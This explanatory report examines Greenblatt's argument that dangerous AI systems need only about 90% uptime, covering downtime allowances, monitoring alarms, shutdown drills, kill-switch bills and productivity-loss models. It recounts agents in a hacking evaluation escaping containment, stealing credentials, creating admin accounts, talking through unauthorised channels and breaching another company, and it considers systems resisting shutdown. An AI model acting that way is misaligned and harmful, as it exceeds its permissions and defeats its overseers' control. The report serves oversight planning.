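# The cost of regularly shutting down powerful AI systems, and how substitution reduces it

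## The proposal and what uptime means

People who run an AI system capable of serious harm can lower the danger by stopping it from time to time, for instance to investigate suspicious behaviour. But they lose the value of the work it would have done during each stop. In a short post, *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated the loss to a developer whose powerful AI system did no research on one random day of each week. He put it at not much more than one-seventh, and "likely somewhat less" because of substitution, meaning that people and other systems would do something else in the meantime.

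Greenblatt works on AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their users. He wrote the post because the point seemed important to him and didn't fit naturally into his group's longer posts on control. He thinks he first heard it from "Buck", evidently Buck Shlegeris, who appears with him on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

### The argument

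AI companies sell access to their best models through APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a model, and they try to keep those APIs running more than 99.9% of the time. Greenblatt considers what meeting this target would require of a company whose model had become dangerous. The company would have people monitor the model and sometimes halt it until they understood what they had seen. Some of these halts would be false alarms. To stay above 99.9%, the company would have to make false alarms very rare, ordinarily by halting the model only on strong evidence, and it would then miss more of the real problems. The reliability target therefore makes the model harder to control.

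A year has 8,760 hours, so 99.9% uptime allows 8.8 hours of downtime from all causes. If one investigation takes a full day, a single false alarm uses up nearly three years' allowance. If investigations take four hours, the company could carry out two a year, provided that nothing else broke. At 90% uptime, it could carry out 36 day-long investigations a year, or 219 four-hour ones.

Greenblatt then argues that the uses he worries about most, open-ended research and development and especially AI safety research, do not need the higher standard. He thinks developers can tolerate the model being down for a moderate fraction of the time in this work, and gives the example of shutting it down on one random day each week. (A random day is a fair stand-in for a false alarm, which can also come on any day.) More generally, he expects 10% downtime to be not considerably worse than a 10% cut in productivity,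 which he thinks developers can probably tolerate for the sake of safety. A developer that accepted this could stop the model for hours or a day whenever something looked wrong, hold shutdown drills, and switch off particular uses when the system met conditions its designers had not planned for.

Greenblatt limits his claim to "the most dangerous and/or important applications", and a reader who replied to the post would still hold everyday tools to four or five nines of uptime. Greenblatt offers no measurements. He estimates that a tenth of the time is worth about a tenth of the output, and he judges that developers' circumstances allow them to bear the loss. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, gives a reason to doubt that judgement. It lists, as one drawback of an emergency shutdown, that a safety-conscious company may fall behind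 competitors that care less about safety. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the loss, and so on Greenblatt's estimate.

### Uptime and nines

Uptime is the share of time a system is available for use. The downtime share is *d* = 1 − uptime. Engineers describe high uptimes by counting nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. With *n* nines, *d* = 10⁻ⁿ, so each additional nine cuts downtime to a tenth.

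| Uptime | Nines | Downtime in a year | Downtime in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7% (one day off in seven) | below one | 52 days | 24 hours |
| 90% | one | 36.5 days | 16.8 hours |
| 99% | two | 3.65 days | 1.7 hours |
| 99.9% | three | 8.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| 99.99% | four | 53 minutes | 1 minute |

One day off in seven gives *d* = 1/7, or 14.3%, and an uptime of 85.7%. That is below one nine, which is why Greenblatt can write that dangerous systems do not need even one nine, although he asks for one in his title. His other figure, 10% downtime, is exactly one nine. The weekly day off adds about 16 more days of downtime a year than that, and its total is about 143 times what three nines permit.

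Very different shutdown schedules can have the same uptime percentage. Fifty-two separate days off and a single stop of seven and a half weeks both give 85.7%, but laboratories would plan for them differently. Uptime also includes time when a system is running but doing its job badly. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), on how firms should prepare for failures of the AI they rely on, treats degradation, more than outage, as the characteristic AI failure. It recommends that firms check a model's outputs against test sets and decide in advance how bad the results must be to count as a failure and trigger a fallback. Under that rule, a customer could count a model as down for a week in a year when its provider recorded no downtime.

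### Shutdown, outage, pause and withdrawal

An outage is an unplanned loss of service caused by a fault. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded 73 minutes of trouble affecting its Claude chatbot, its API and its coding tool. A shutdown is a deliberate, temporary stop to a system or some of its uses. Anthropic's engineers did this on a small scale the same day. While working on a fault that kept Claude from joining new video calls, they turned off the feature that makes it join calls automatically, but left calls in progress alone.

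"Pause" here means a laboratory's decision to stop training, testing or using a model until it has dealt with a problem. A pause has no fixed end. A laboratory can stop training its next model while the current one keeps answering requests. Customers may never notice such a pause, and it does not appear in public uptime figures.

A permanent withdrawal is different again, although writers often call it a shutdown too. *Deployment Corrections* uses the term for two examples: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down because of its toxic output, and Galactica, a language model that Meta took down because of its hallucinations, or false statements. Microsoft and Meta ended those services and so lost all the work the systems might have done later, whereas a developer that shuts a system down temporarily loses only the hours of the stop. *Deployment Corrections* also raises the concern that companies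 may grow less willing to pull a model once many other products depend on it, which applies to both temporary shutdowns and permanent withdrawals.

Greenblatt's proposal is about shutdowns, while nearly all the public records are of outages. An hour of outage probably costs more than an hour of shutdown, because it comes without warning and often interrupts a task. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) contrasts a chatbot user, who loses a conversation, with a company whose autonomous agent stops halfway through a job, which affects every process the agent was managing. Outages may also come at worse times. The blog post *Grow fast and overload things* attributes the unreliability of AI services to demand that rises faster and less predictably than providers can handle. If that is right, the services tend to fail when people want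 them most, whereas shutdowns on randomly chosen days would not favor busy periods.

### What providers achieved in 2026

Greenblatt's first premise is about what companies aim for, and their published record is more mixed. Based on a March 2026 reading, *Grow fast and overload things* reported 98.86% uptime for ChatGPT, short of two nines (99%), and found that no service at OpenAI or Anthropic except OpenAI's video generator Sora had reached 99.9%. (Its author dislikes nines as a measure and used them for lack of an alternative.) OpenAI (2026) published much higher figures for December 2025 to March 2026, 99.91% for ChatGPT and 99.99% for the APIs. The reason for the difference is unclear.

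Anthropic published further 90-day figures on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). By the August reading, all its main services except the office assistant Cowork had improved. OpenAI listed 99.26% uptime for ChatGPT in early September. The last column of the table converts each percentage into hours of downtime per 90 days. Over that period, 99.9% uptime would allow 2.2 hours of downtime, while shutting down one day a week would take 309 hours.

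| Service | Reading | Uptime | Hours down per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | March 2026, *Grow fast and overload things* | 98.86% | 24.6 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI | 99.91% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT | September 2026, OpenAI | 99.26% | 16.0 |
| OpenAI APIs | September 2026, OpenAI | 99.97% | 0.6 |
| Claude chatbot | June 2026, Anthropic | 98.82% | 25.5 |
| Claude chatbot | August 2026, Anthropic | 99.36% | 13.8 |
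| Claude API | June 2026, Anthropic | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Claude API | August 2026, Anthropic | 99.46% | 11.7 |

These percentages depend heavily on how a company adds up the parts of a service. OpenAI's 99.26% for ChatGPT covers sixteen components. Conversations were available 99.95% of the time, and only one component, the agent that carries out tasks for the user, fell below 99.9%. The sixteen downtimes add up to about 0.80 percentage points, close to ChatGPT's overall downtime of 0.74 points, which suggests that OpenAI counts ChatGPT as down whenever any part of it is. A change in that method might explain the two March figures, though nothing confirms it. OpenAI also cautions that availability can vary with a customer's subscription, model and features.

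Greenblatt wrote about APIs, and OpenAI's met the three-nines standard while Anthropic's missed it. In the 90 days to late August, Anthropic's API was down for longer than three nines would allow in a whole year. This only slightly weakens the argument, because a company content with 99.3% uptime would still be limited to 61 hours of downtime a year. That is enough for two and a half investigations of a day each, with nothing left for ordinary faults, and the company's monitoring would still have to be nearly free of false alarms. The record is weak evidence for the other side too. Customers have tolerated downtime of around 1%, and The Next Web put OpenAI's weekly users at 900 million in July despite four incidents in four days, but shutting down one day a week would mean more than ten times as much downtime. Status pages also cover only services for customers, not the internal research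 that Greenblatt has in mind.

Problem reports from users, a second kind of evidence, look much more alarming. Ookla, which measures internet performance, analysed 3.72 million reports that people in the United States made through Downdetector, a fault-reporting site, between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), major disruption days at ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the fourth, and then to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

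Ookla was counting complaints, though, rather than measuring downtime. A disruption day is one on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily reports, however long the trouble lasted. Because the median covers all 471 days, a service that gained many users during that period will cross the threshold more often towards the end even if it fails no more often than before. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow from mid-July, as more people began using it, so some of the increase in its disruption days is probably due to user growth. ChatGPT's median was already high, which made the threshold harder to reach, and it recorded only two disruption days in the same quarter for which one reading of its status page put its uptime below two nines. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) adds that what looks to a user like a failure of the AI platform may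 be a fault in a cloud provider, a login service or a network route.

People can also report faults in the wrong product. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* describes a 46-minute fault on 1 December 2026 that affected only the pages and tools that show OpenAI's customers their usage. The models were working, yet more than 80% of the Downdetector reports at the time concerned ChatGPT. An October article of the same title notes that the number of reports is not the number of people affected. It also cites a monitoring service that had counted 45 OpenAI incidents in 90 days, only one of them major, with a median length of just under two hours.

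The distinction matters because a service can have many disruption days but little downtime. Claude had disruption days on 43% of the days in the first quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's nearest figure, for the 90 days to 10 June, has its chatbot down for 1.2% of the time. Ookla counted 51 disruption days across four services over the 90 days of that quarter, or 14.2% of 360 service-days. That is almost one in seven, but it does not mean that AI users already live with Greenblatt's weekly day off.

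## What the downtime is used for: investigations and shutdown drills

In *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, Greenblatt names three uses for downtime: investigations, shutdown drills and stops that affect only some of a system's uses. All three draw on the same hours as ordinary faults, so a developer can treat its yearly downtime as an allowance and work out how much of it each one takes.

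### The downtime allowance

A downtime share of *d* allows 8,760 × *d* hours of downtime a year. If every alarm stops the system for *h* hours, the developer can investigate 8,760 × *d* / *h* alarms a year. At 90% uptime, that is 36 alarms a year if each investigation takes a day. If staff could settle every alarm in half an hour, they could handle 17 a year at 99.9% uptime and 1,752 at 90%, which is nearly five a day. But they would probably miss things in half an hour that they would find in a day.

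The number of alarms depends on how much evidence the developer requires before stopping the system. A developer that requires less evidence will stop the system more often, both for real problems and for harmless events. An invented example shows how the allowance limits this choice. Suppose ten real problems arise in a year, each alarm stops the whole system for four hours, and the developer can choose among three settings.

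| Setting | Alarms a year | False alarms | Real problems caught, out of ten | Hours down | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 99.9% |
| Medium | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 99.1% |
| Sensitive | 200 | 192 | 8 | 800 | 90.9% |

A developer that has promised 99.9% uptime can use only the strict setting, which catches one of the ten problems. A promise of 99% allows the medium setting, which catches four, and a promise of 90% allows the sensitive one, which catches eight. Each additional problem takes more downtime to catch as the setting gets more sensitive. Moving from strict to medium takes 72 more hours and catches three more problems, at 24 hours each. Moving from medium to sensitive takes 720 more hours and catches four more, at 180 hours each. Losing 180 hours of work to catch one more problem may well be worthwhile for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but not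 for one whose worst likely mistake is a corrupted file.

The example assumes that some of the weaker warnings point to real problems. If the developer's monitoring can hardly tell real problems from harmless events, a lower bar mostly adds false alarms. On the sensitive setting, 24 of every 25 alarms are also false, so staff who have investigated a long run of them may dismiss the next one too quickly and catch fewer than eight problems.

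Ordinary faults also use some of the downtime. At the failure rate reported in August, Anthropic's API would be down for about 47 hours a year. A developer with that record and the sensitive setting would use 847 of its 876 hours, leaving 29 for drills.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following month, OpenAI published a rule for pausing work on suspicion. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

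Greenblatt imagines people stopping the system first and investigating afterwards. Under OpenAI's rule, the work continues for the first half hour, so a false alarm that staff clear within that time causes no downtime, but the response is slower. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags something, so an agent could continue for about an hour before anyone pauses it, even if everybody meets the target.

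Four numbers determine what a rule like this costs in a year: the number of alarms (*N*), the share that responders cannot clear in time (*u*), the average length of a pause in hours (*h*), and the share of the system's work that each pause stops (*w*). As long as pauses do not overlap, the lost share is

*d* = *N* × *u* × *h* × *w* / 8,760.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are ten alarms a week, responders fail to clear one in ten, and each pause stops all work for eight hours. That makes 520 alarms, 52 pauses and 416 hours of downtime a year, or 4.7% of the time. If each pause stopped only a tenth of the work, less than 0.5% of the year's work would be lost. OpenAI's statement includes none of these numbers for its own alarms, so the amount of work actually lost under the rule is unknown.

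The rule covers only some of what OpenAI runs. The company requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also required monitoring whenever its newer model Astra uses tools. OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring takes up this computing power even in a year without alarms, so downtime is only part of the burden of investigations.

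According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the break-in, a security tool raised an alert about unusual activity in an internal research system at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff later connected the alert with ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that the agents were taking. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then, agents had stolen credentials and read 956 stored secrets, taken over a machine in OpenAI's own cloud, and created an administrator account for themselves.

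If responders had followed the 30-minute rule that day, they would have paused the activity at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the alert did not show which activity to pause, so to be sure of stopping the right one, they might have had to halt a large part of OpenAI's research for what could have been a false alarm. Halting the whole system for five and a half hours uses nearly two-thirds of a year's downtime allowance at 99.9% uptime, but less than 1% at 90%. With the larger allowance, staff could order a halt of that length several times a month. OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight.

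The next step is to automate the decision to shut down. OpenAI is working on infrastructure to end an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond within a short time. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company also aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. OpenAI already does this for customers on a very small scale. Its developer page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that can stop a single conversation, and warns that the monitor may flag legitimate activity.

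Automatic stops need a larger downtime allowance, because the system shuts down at every alarm, including those that staff would have cleared within half an hour. In the invented example, stopping at once adds half an hour to each of the 520 alarms, or 260 hours in all, which raises total downtime from 4.7% to 7.7%. Both figures are within the downtime that 90% uptime allows, but exceed what 99% allows. A developer without enough allowed downtime would have to limit automatic stops to its most serious alarms, as OpenAI apparently intends to do.

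### Stopping some uses and leaving others running

In engineering, a system's design basis is the set of conditions it was built to withstand. Greenblatt borrows the term and suggests that a developer should temporarily shut down some uses of an AI system when it encounters conditions outside the design basis, even if nobody suspects the system of anything. Suppose a developer has tested its safeguards on agents that write code in a closed environment, and then finds that one team has given its agents passwords to the main computing cluster, which the tests did not cover. The developer would stop those agents until someone had extended the tests or taken the passwords away, and other teams could carry on. OpenAI did something similar after the July break-in, when it paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

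Google's reliability engineers have long based how much of a service they stop on the kind of fault. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, gives the example of an app for managing contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the app stays up. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, they consider it appropriate to take the whole service down while they find the fault and clean up after it.

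Google also measures availability in a way that suits partial stops. Some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working, so Google counts the share of requests that succeed rather than the hours the service is running. A service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day and has a target of 99.99% is allowed 250 failures. By the same method, stopping a tenth of an AI system's work for ten hours uses as much of the allowance as stopping all of it for one hour. A developer that can stop small parts of its work can therefore respond to many more alarms within the same allowance.

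To shut down some of its AI systems while the others keep running, a developer has to keep them separate. Google describes how it can run its large storage system, Bigtable, on two kinds of cluster. One serves applications that need fast, reliable answers, and the other handles bulk analysis, which can tolerate less reliability and may cost as little as a tenth as much to run. A developer that kept its research agents apart from its customer services could likewise stop the agents without interrupting service to customers. OpenAI is building tools that let responders halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or evaluation type.

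Stopping part of a system is enough only if the problem has not spread beyond that part. OpenAI found that in July its models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited weaknesses in their shared infrastructure. Stopping one run would have left the others free to use anything it had already passed on. When responders cannot tell how far a problem has spread, they have to stop more than they would like, and a developer should allow enough downtime for those cases too.

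### Error budgets and planned outages

Software companies already manage downtime as an allowance called an error budget, which is the gap between a service's reliability target and 100%. A target of 99.99% leaves a budget of 0.01%. *My notes on the SRE book*, a reader's summary of Google's handbook, says engineers may use the budget for anything they want, as long as they don't exceed it.

Google introduced error budgets to settle a conflict between product developers and reliability engineers. It judges developers largely on how fast they release new features and engineers on how well the service stays up, so developers want frequent changes and engineers resist them. *Embracing Risk* observes that the balance they reach may only reflect who negotiates better. Once they agree on a budget, they no longer have to argue over every case. An AI developer has a similar conflict between researchers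 who want the system running and safety staff who want to stop it when something looks wrong. If management has already set aside a tenth of the year for downtime, stopping the system for a false alarm only uses some of that time, and safety staff will find it easier to stop it the next time.

The comparison stops working once the budget is used up. A web company can then sensibly avoid anything that might cause more downtime, but an AI developer that has used up its hours by October still has to stop the system if it sees a serious warning. The allowance should therefore be a planning figure, not a limit. A developer that keeps exceeding it should find out why there are so many alarms before it raises the threshold for stopping.

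Google also takes some services down on purpose because they have been too reliable. In *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, Ross and Rensin (2017), who worked on reliability at Google, explain why with an imaginary service that has a target of 99% availability but runs at 99.99% for six months. Customers come to assume it is always there and build it into their own systems. When it fails for a few hours, they treat the outage as an emergency, although the company never promised anything better. Ross and Rensin conclude that a target should hold "from above and below".

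A real example is Chubby, Google's internal lock service, which programs use to agree on which of them may change a shared resource. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built services that could not work without it. Its engineers now switch it off for a while each quarter if real faults haven't already brought its availability down to the target. If an AI developer kept its system available 99.9% of the time for two years, users would probably come to depend on it in the same way, and they would then lose far more than a day's work during the first day-long investigation. Regular stops keep users prepared, which helps limit the work lost in each later stop.

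Greenblatt compares drills to scheduled brownouts. Before a software company retires an interface, it may switch it off for short, announced periods. Users who missed the notices see their programs fail and can fix them before the interface is gone for good. A shutdown drill exposes hidden dependence in the same way, but users of an AI system need only a fallback that lasts until the system returns, whereas users of a retired interface need a permanent replacement.

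### A shutdown drill, step by step

Greenblatt writes that drills help ensure that the shutdown process works and uncover unknown uses in which a sudden stop would do serious damage. Ross and Rensin describe an exercise at Google that serves the second purpose well. Google had servers that let engineers reach internal services from outside for testing. The support team had promised to respond within one business day, so the servers could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to respond. Teams still came to depend on them for important work, and a failure of a few hours caused widespread alarm. Google has since deliberately blocked the servers once a quarter. An AI developer could adapt this exercise, with some extra steps for a system that acts on its own.

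An AI developer would start by choosing the scope of the drill, which might be one model, one team's agents or every use in the company. Google exempts a short list of services from its exercise. The developer would want to exempt any use where a sudden stop could injure someone, but it should keep its list short, because it will learn nothing about the uses it exempts.

The developer next has to decide whether to announce the drill. The owners of Google's servers send out a warning first. A warning lets users save their work and plan around the stop, which makes the drill less disruptive but also less realistic, since real alarms come without warning. The blog post *B2B SaaS products should have frequent periodic downtime* argues that business software could disrupt its users less if it closed regularly at a known time, even if its total downtime were longer. It adds that engineers who rarely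 take a system down lack practice when they need to do it. The post offers reasoning but no measurements, though its point about practice matches Google's experience. A developer could begin with announced drills and later tell staff only which month to expect one.

Staff should shut the system down with the procedure and tools they would use in an emergency. Whoever is on duty at night or on a weekend should run at least some of the drills. The team records when the order was given and when the last activity ended.

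It is hard to tell when the last activity ended, and ordinary brownouts offer little guidance. AI agents can start other agents, schedule jobs for later and open accounts, so staff need to check computing use, network traffic and logins rather than rely only on the shutdown tool's report of success. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July but did not fully block new ones until the next day. At 00:55, more than seven hours after they started, they deleted an administrator account that an agent had created. Timing only the first command would have made the shutdown seem far quicker than it was.

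While the system is down, the team records what breaks. Google keeps its block in place for several hours unless it causes a major problem, in which case engineers can quickly reverse it. The owners then receive a list of the services that were using the servers inappropriately and help the teams concerned move them elsewhere. An AI developer's list would include crashed jobs, lost work, people who could not continue, and fallbacks that failed to start.

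Finally, someone has to approve the restart and decide what comes back first. This should be simple after a drill, but after a real alarm staff will have to judge whether they understand the cause well enough to restart, probably under pressure from colleagues who want to get back to work. OpenAI plans to decide in advance who may pause activity and who approves its restoration. A drill can show whether everyone agrees on who has these roles.

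Four shutdown drills a year, at four hours each, would take 16 hours. That is nearly double the yearly downtime allowed at 99.9% uptime, but less than 2% of the downtime allowed at 90%, and it would fit into the 29 hours left over in the invented example. A developer might not have to count drills against the allowance at all. Google once gave its advertising front end regular maintenance windows, because customers mostly used it during business hours, and recorded them as planned downtime, separate from the unplanned downtime that its targets cover. Announced drills could also be recorded as planned downtime, but stops for investigations could not, because the alarms that prompt them can't be scheduled.

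### What a drill cannot show

A developer that passes its shutdown drills knows that its staff and tools can stop an AI system that is behaving normally. In a real emergency, the system may already have access to computers outside the developer's control, or may be interfering with the attempt to stop it. The developer can make drills harder by having people play the part of an uncooperative system, but it has to guess what such a system would do.

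A drill also doesn't test the decision to shut down, because the date is already set and nobody has to judge whether a confusing alert justifies stopping the company's research. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders didn't begin to stop anything until five and a half hours after the alert. A test of how fast they could carry out an order would not have measured that delay.

Short drills reveal little about long shutdowns. Over four hours, people can turn to other tasks and let the AI system's work pile up. Over two weeks, they would run out of other tasks and miss deadlines. Google's practice of reversing its block when a major problem appears is a sensible precaution, but it also limits what engineers learn, because they may never reach the second major problem. To learn what a week without its AI system would be like, a developer has to go without it for a week or study cases where others have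 had to.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Governments have taken more interest in the power to order a shutdown than in practising one. For example, The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market.

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down completely.

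The bill would also require the homeland security secretary, when writing the rules, to consider a graduated scheme of measures short of a full shutdown. A company might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. These provisions match Greenblatt's idea of stopping only some uses. They also cover the use of a fallback, which largely determines how much a shutdown costs.

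After a serious incident, the secretary could order a shutdown. The company could appeal, but would have to comply in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Qualifying incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, at least ten deaths, damage of $100 million or more, and loss of control over the system. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it is unclear whether the July break-in, which began in an evaluation and ended in another company's systems, would have counted.

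The bill does not require shutdown drills. Officials would check a company's compliance only after ordering a shutdown, so the first full test of the procedure could be a real emergency. The secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could recommend drills. Lieu has defended the bill by saying that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," citing a June order under export-control law that took two Anthropic models offline. The same reasoning would support requiring companies to rehearse the procedure in advance. The bill was still in committee on 2 September, according to The Next Web.

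A British proposal did include drills. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) as an amendment to a cyber security bill. It would have let the government take powers to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Regulations under those powers would have had to make data centre operators hold "regular emergency exercises" to ensure that they could safely receive and carry out a shutdown order. Operators would also have had to report the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting. The amendment did not specify how often to hold the exercises or how much of a data centre they should stop. An operator might have complied by testing its communications and halting very briefly, which would reveal little about what users depend on.

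Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs debated the amendment together with many others on 16 June. One of the others was a more general clause that would have made operators of essential services test their systems periodically and give regulators the results on request. The bill then went to the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed his own last-resort shutdown power, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. This suggests that the Commons had not adopted Sobel's. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) shows the bill in Grand Committee, where members of the Lords examine it in detail, and it was still there in about early September.

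## The loss in proportion to lost time

Suppose an AI system produces *r* units of work per hour when it is on, is off for a share *d* of the year, and nobody does its work while it is off. In a year it produces 8,760 × *r* × (1 − *d*) units, so it loses a share *d* of the output it would have produced by running all year. The loss of one-seventh, or 14.3%, in Greenblatt's estimate is this proportional loss.

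The calculation rests on four assumptions: every hour of the system's work is equally valuable, no other work has to wait for the system, shutdowns do not come at the worst moments, and restarting causes no further loss. None of these is quite true. The last matters most, because the loss from restarting depends on how a developer divides up the downtime.

### Output lost and time added

Shutting the system down for a fraction *d* of the time lengthens a project with a fixed amount of work by a fraction larger than *d*. A project that needs *T* days of the system's work takes *T* / (1 − *d*) calendar days, which is longer than *T* by a fraction *d* / (1 − *d*). With one day off in seven, the developer gets one-seventh less done in a year, but a project that needs 300 days of work takes one-sixth longer, because 50 days off are added to the 300.

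| Downtime share | Output lost in a year | Time added to a fixed project |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 14.3% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| 25% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Confusing lost output with delay does little harm at the levels of downtime Greenblatt discusses, but the gap between them grows quickly as downtime increases. A safety team with a year to work before the next model is released would want to know how much output it will lose, while a developer afraid of being overtaken would want to know the delay, since a rival that started the same project on the same day and never stopped would finish 50 days earlier.

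### Hours that are worth more than others

In a training run, hours are nearly interchangeable, because the machines repeat the same operation on new data. Research is less regular, and a day's work may matter much more before a deadline than after it. If the stopped hours are worth *v* times the average hour, the loss is *d* × *v*. Stopping during hours worth 20% more than average would raise the loss from 14.3% to 17.1%.

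If shutdown days are chosen at random, they will be worth as much as the average day in the long run. Shutdowns triggered by alarms may fall on more valuable days, because alarms are probably more common when a developer runs many agents or gives them unfamiliar work, and it may do both when it most needs results.

When work compounds, later hours also produce more than earlier ones. Suppose each advance in research speeds up the next, so that a laboratory's results double every six months. After a year without shutdowns, it has four times the results it started with. If it shuts down one day in seven, it has only six-sevenths of a year of working time and reaches about 3.3 times, which is 18% less. It would need one-sixth longer to reach four times. For work that builds on itself, the delay is therefore the steadier measure, because the output lost by a given date depends on how fast the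 work was growing.

### Work that waits for the system

Consider a laboratory where an AI system does 60% of the research and people do the rest. If the system is shut down a seventh of the time and the people keep working, the laboratory loses 8.6% of its total output. If the people all wait for the system to return, it loses 14.3%. Waiting alone can't raise the loss above *d*, the fraction of time the system is shut down, as long as everyone resumes work when the system does.

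The loss exceeds *d* when the delay lasts longer than the stop. For example, an agent may be preparing an experiment for a machine that its team can use only on Thursdays. If the developer stops the agent on Wednesday, the team gets its result a week late. The laboratory as a whole loses less than the team does if another group can use the machine that Thursday.

Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell (2014), in *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Productivity?*, studied 22 Indian textile plants whose electricity supply stopped on a scheduled day each week. The plants lost only 1.1% of their output, far less than a seventh. However, they all owned generators and could adjust nearly all their labour and materials to the schedule.

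Plants without generators did much worse in the same economists' simulations. With 7.1% of the electricity demanded in India going unsupplied, these plants lost 9.6% of their revenue, about a third more than a loss in proportion to the shortage. When the power fails, a plant wastes whatever it cannot store, such as the time of workers who have already arrived. Plants therefore hire and buy less, so they produce less even when the power is on. A laboratory that could not count on its AI system might likewise start fewer projects that need it. These figures come from a draft. The published version, *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?* (2016), puts the average plant's revenue loss at 5 to 10%, compared with just under 5% in the draft.

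### The cost of restarting

Each stop wastes some time beyond the stop itself. Staff have to load the system again and check it, and the system has to redo any work it had not saved. Call this *h* hours for each stop of *H* hours. Each stop then costs *H* + *h* hours of work instead of *H*, so the total loss is

*d* × (1 + *h* / *H*).

If a developer stops its systems for one day in every seven and each stop wastes another three hours, it loses 16.1% of its output. If it splits the same downtime into one-hour stops that each waste another hour, it loses 28.6%.

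Records from training runs give a rough estimate of *h*. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers several months of training on a cluster of 504 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. During most of the run, the training software saved a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to continue, about every 2.2 hours. In 23 sessions that ended abnormally, the cluster lost an average of 0.98 hours of work done since the last checkpoint, close to the 1.1 hours expected if failures come at random. Loading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes on average, which makes *h* about 1.5 hours. When operators stopped a session just after a save, they lost only 0.05 to 0.1 hours of work, which reduces *h* to about 0.6 hours.

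The table applies these values, and the less favourable three hours, to a system that is off for one-seventh of the time.

| Length of each stop | Stops a year | Loss if *h* = 0.6 hours | Loss if *h* = 1.5 hours | Loss if *h* = 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,251 | 22.9% | 35.7% | 57.1% |
| 4 hours | 313 | 16.4% | 19.6% | 25.0% |
| 1 day | 52 | 14.6% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| 1 week | 7 | 14.3% | 14.4% | 14.5% |

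Greenblatt's estimate of "not much more than 1 part in 7" holds up well for day-long stops. It would not hold if a developer split the same downtime into more than a thousand brief halts, unless each restart took only minutes.

*BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 28,000 training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Jobs on more than 100 GPUs usually took six or seven minutes to start, though some took 15 or more. Startup time depended on more than the number of chips. One job on 11,520 GPUs took under five minutes to launch, load its checkpoint and prepare its data, while another on 384 machines, with a much larger checkpoint, took 16 minutes.

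Large developers also restart far more often than a weekly shutdown would require. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs had 26 full startups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. At seven minutes each, the startups would have taken three hours, or 14% of the period. That job had unusually many problems, but Lablup's cluster also stopped abnormally once for every 56 hours of training.

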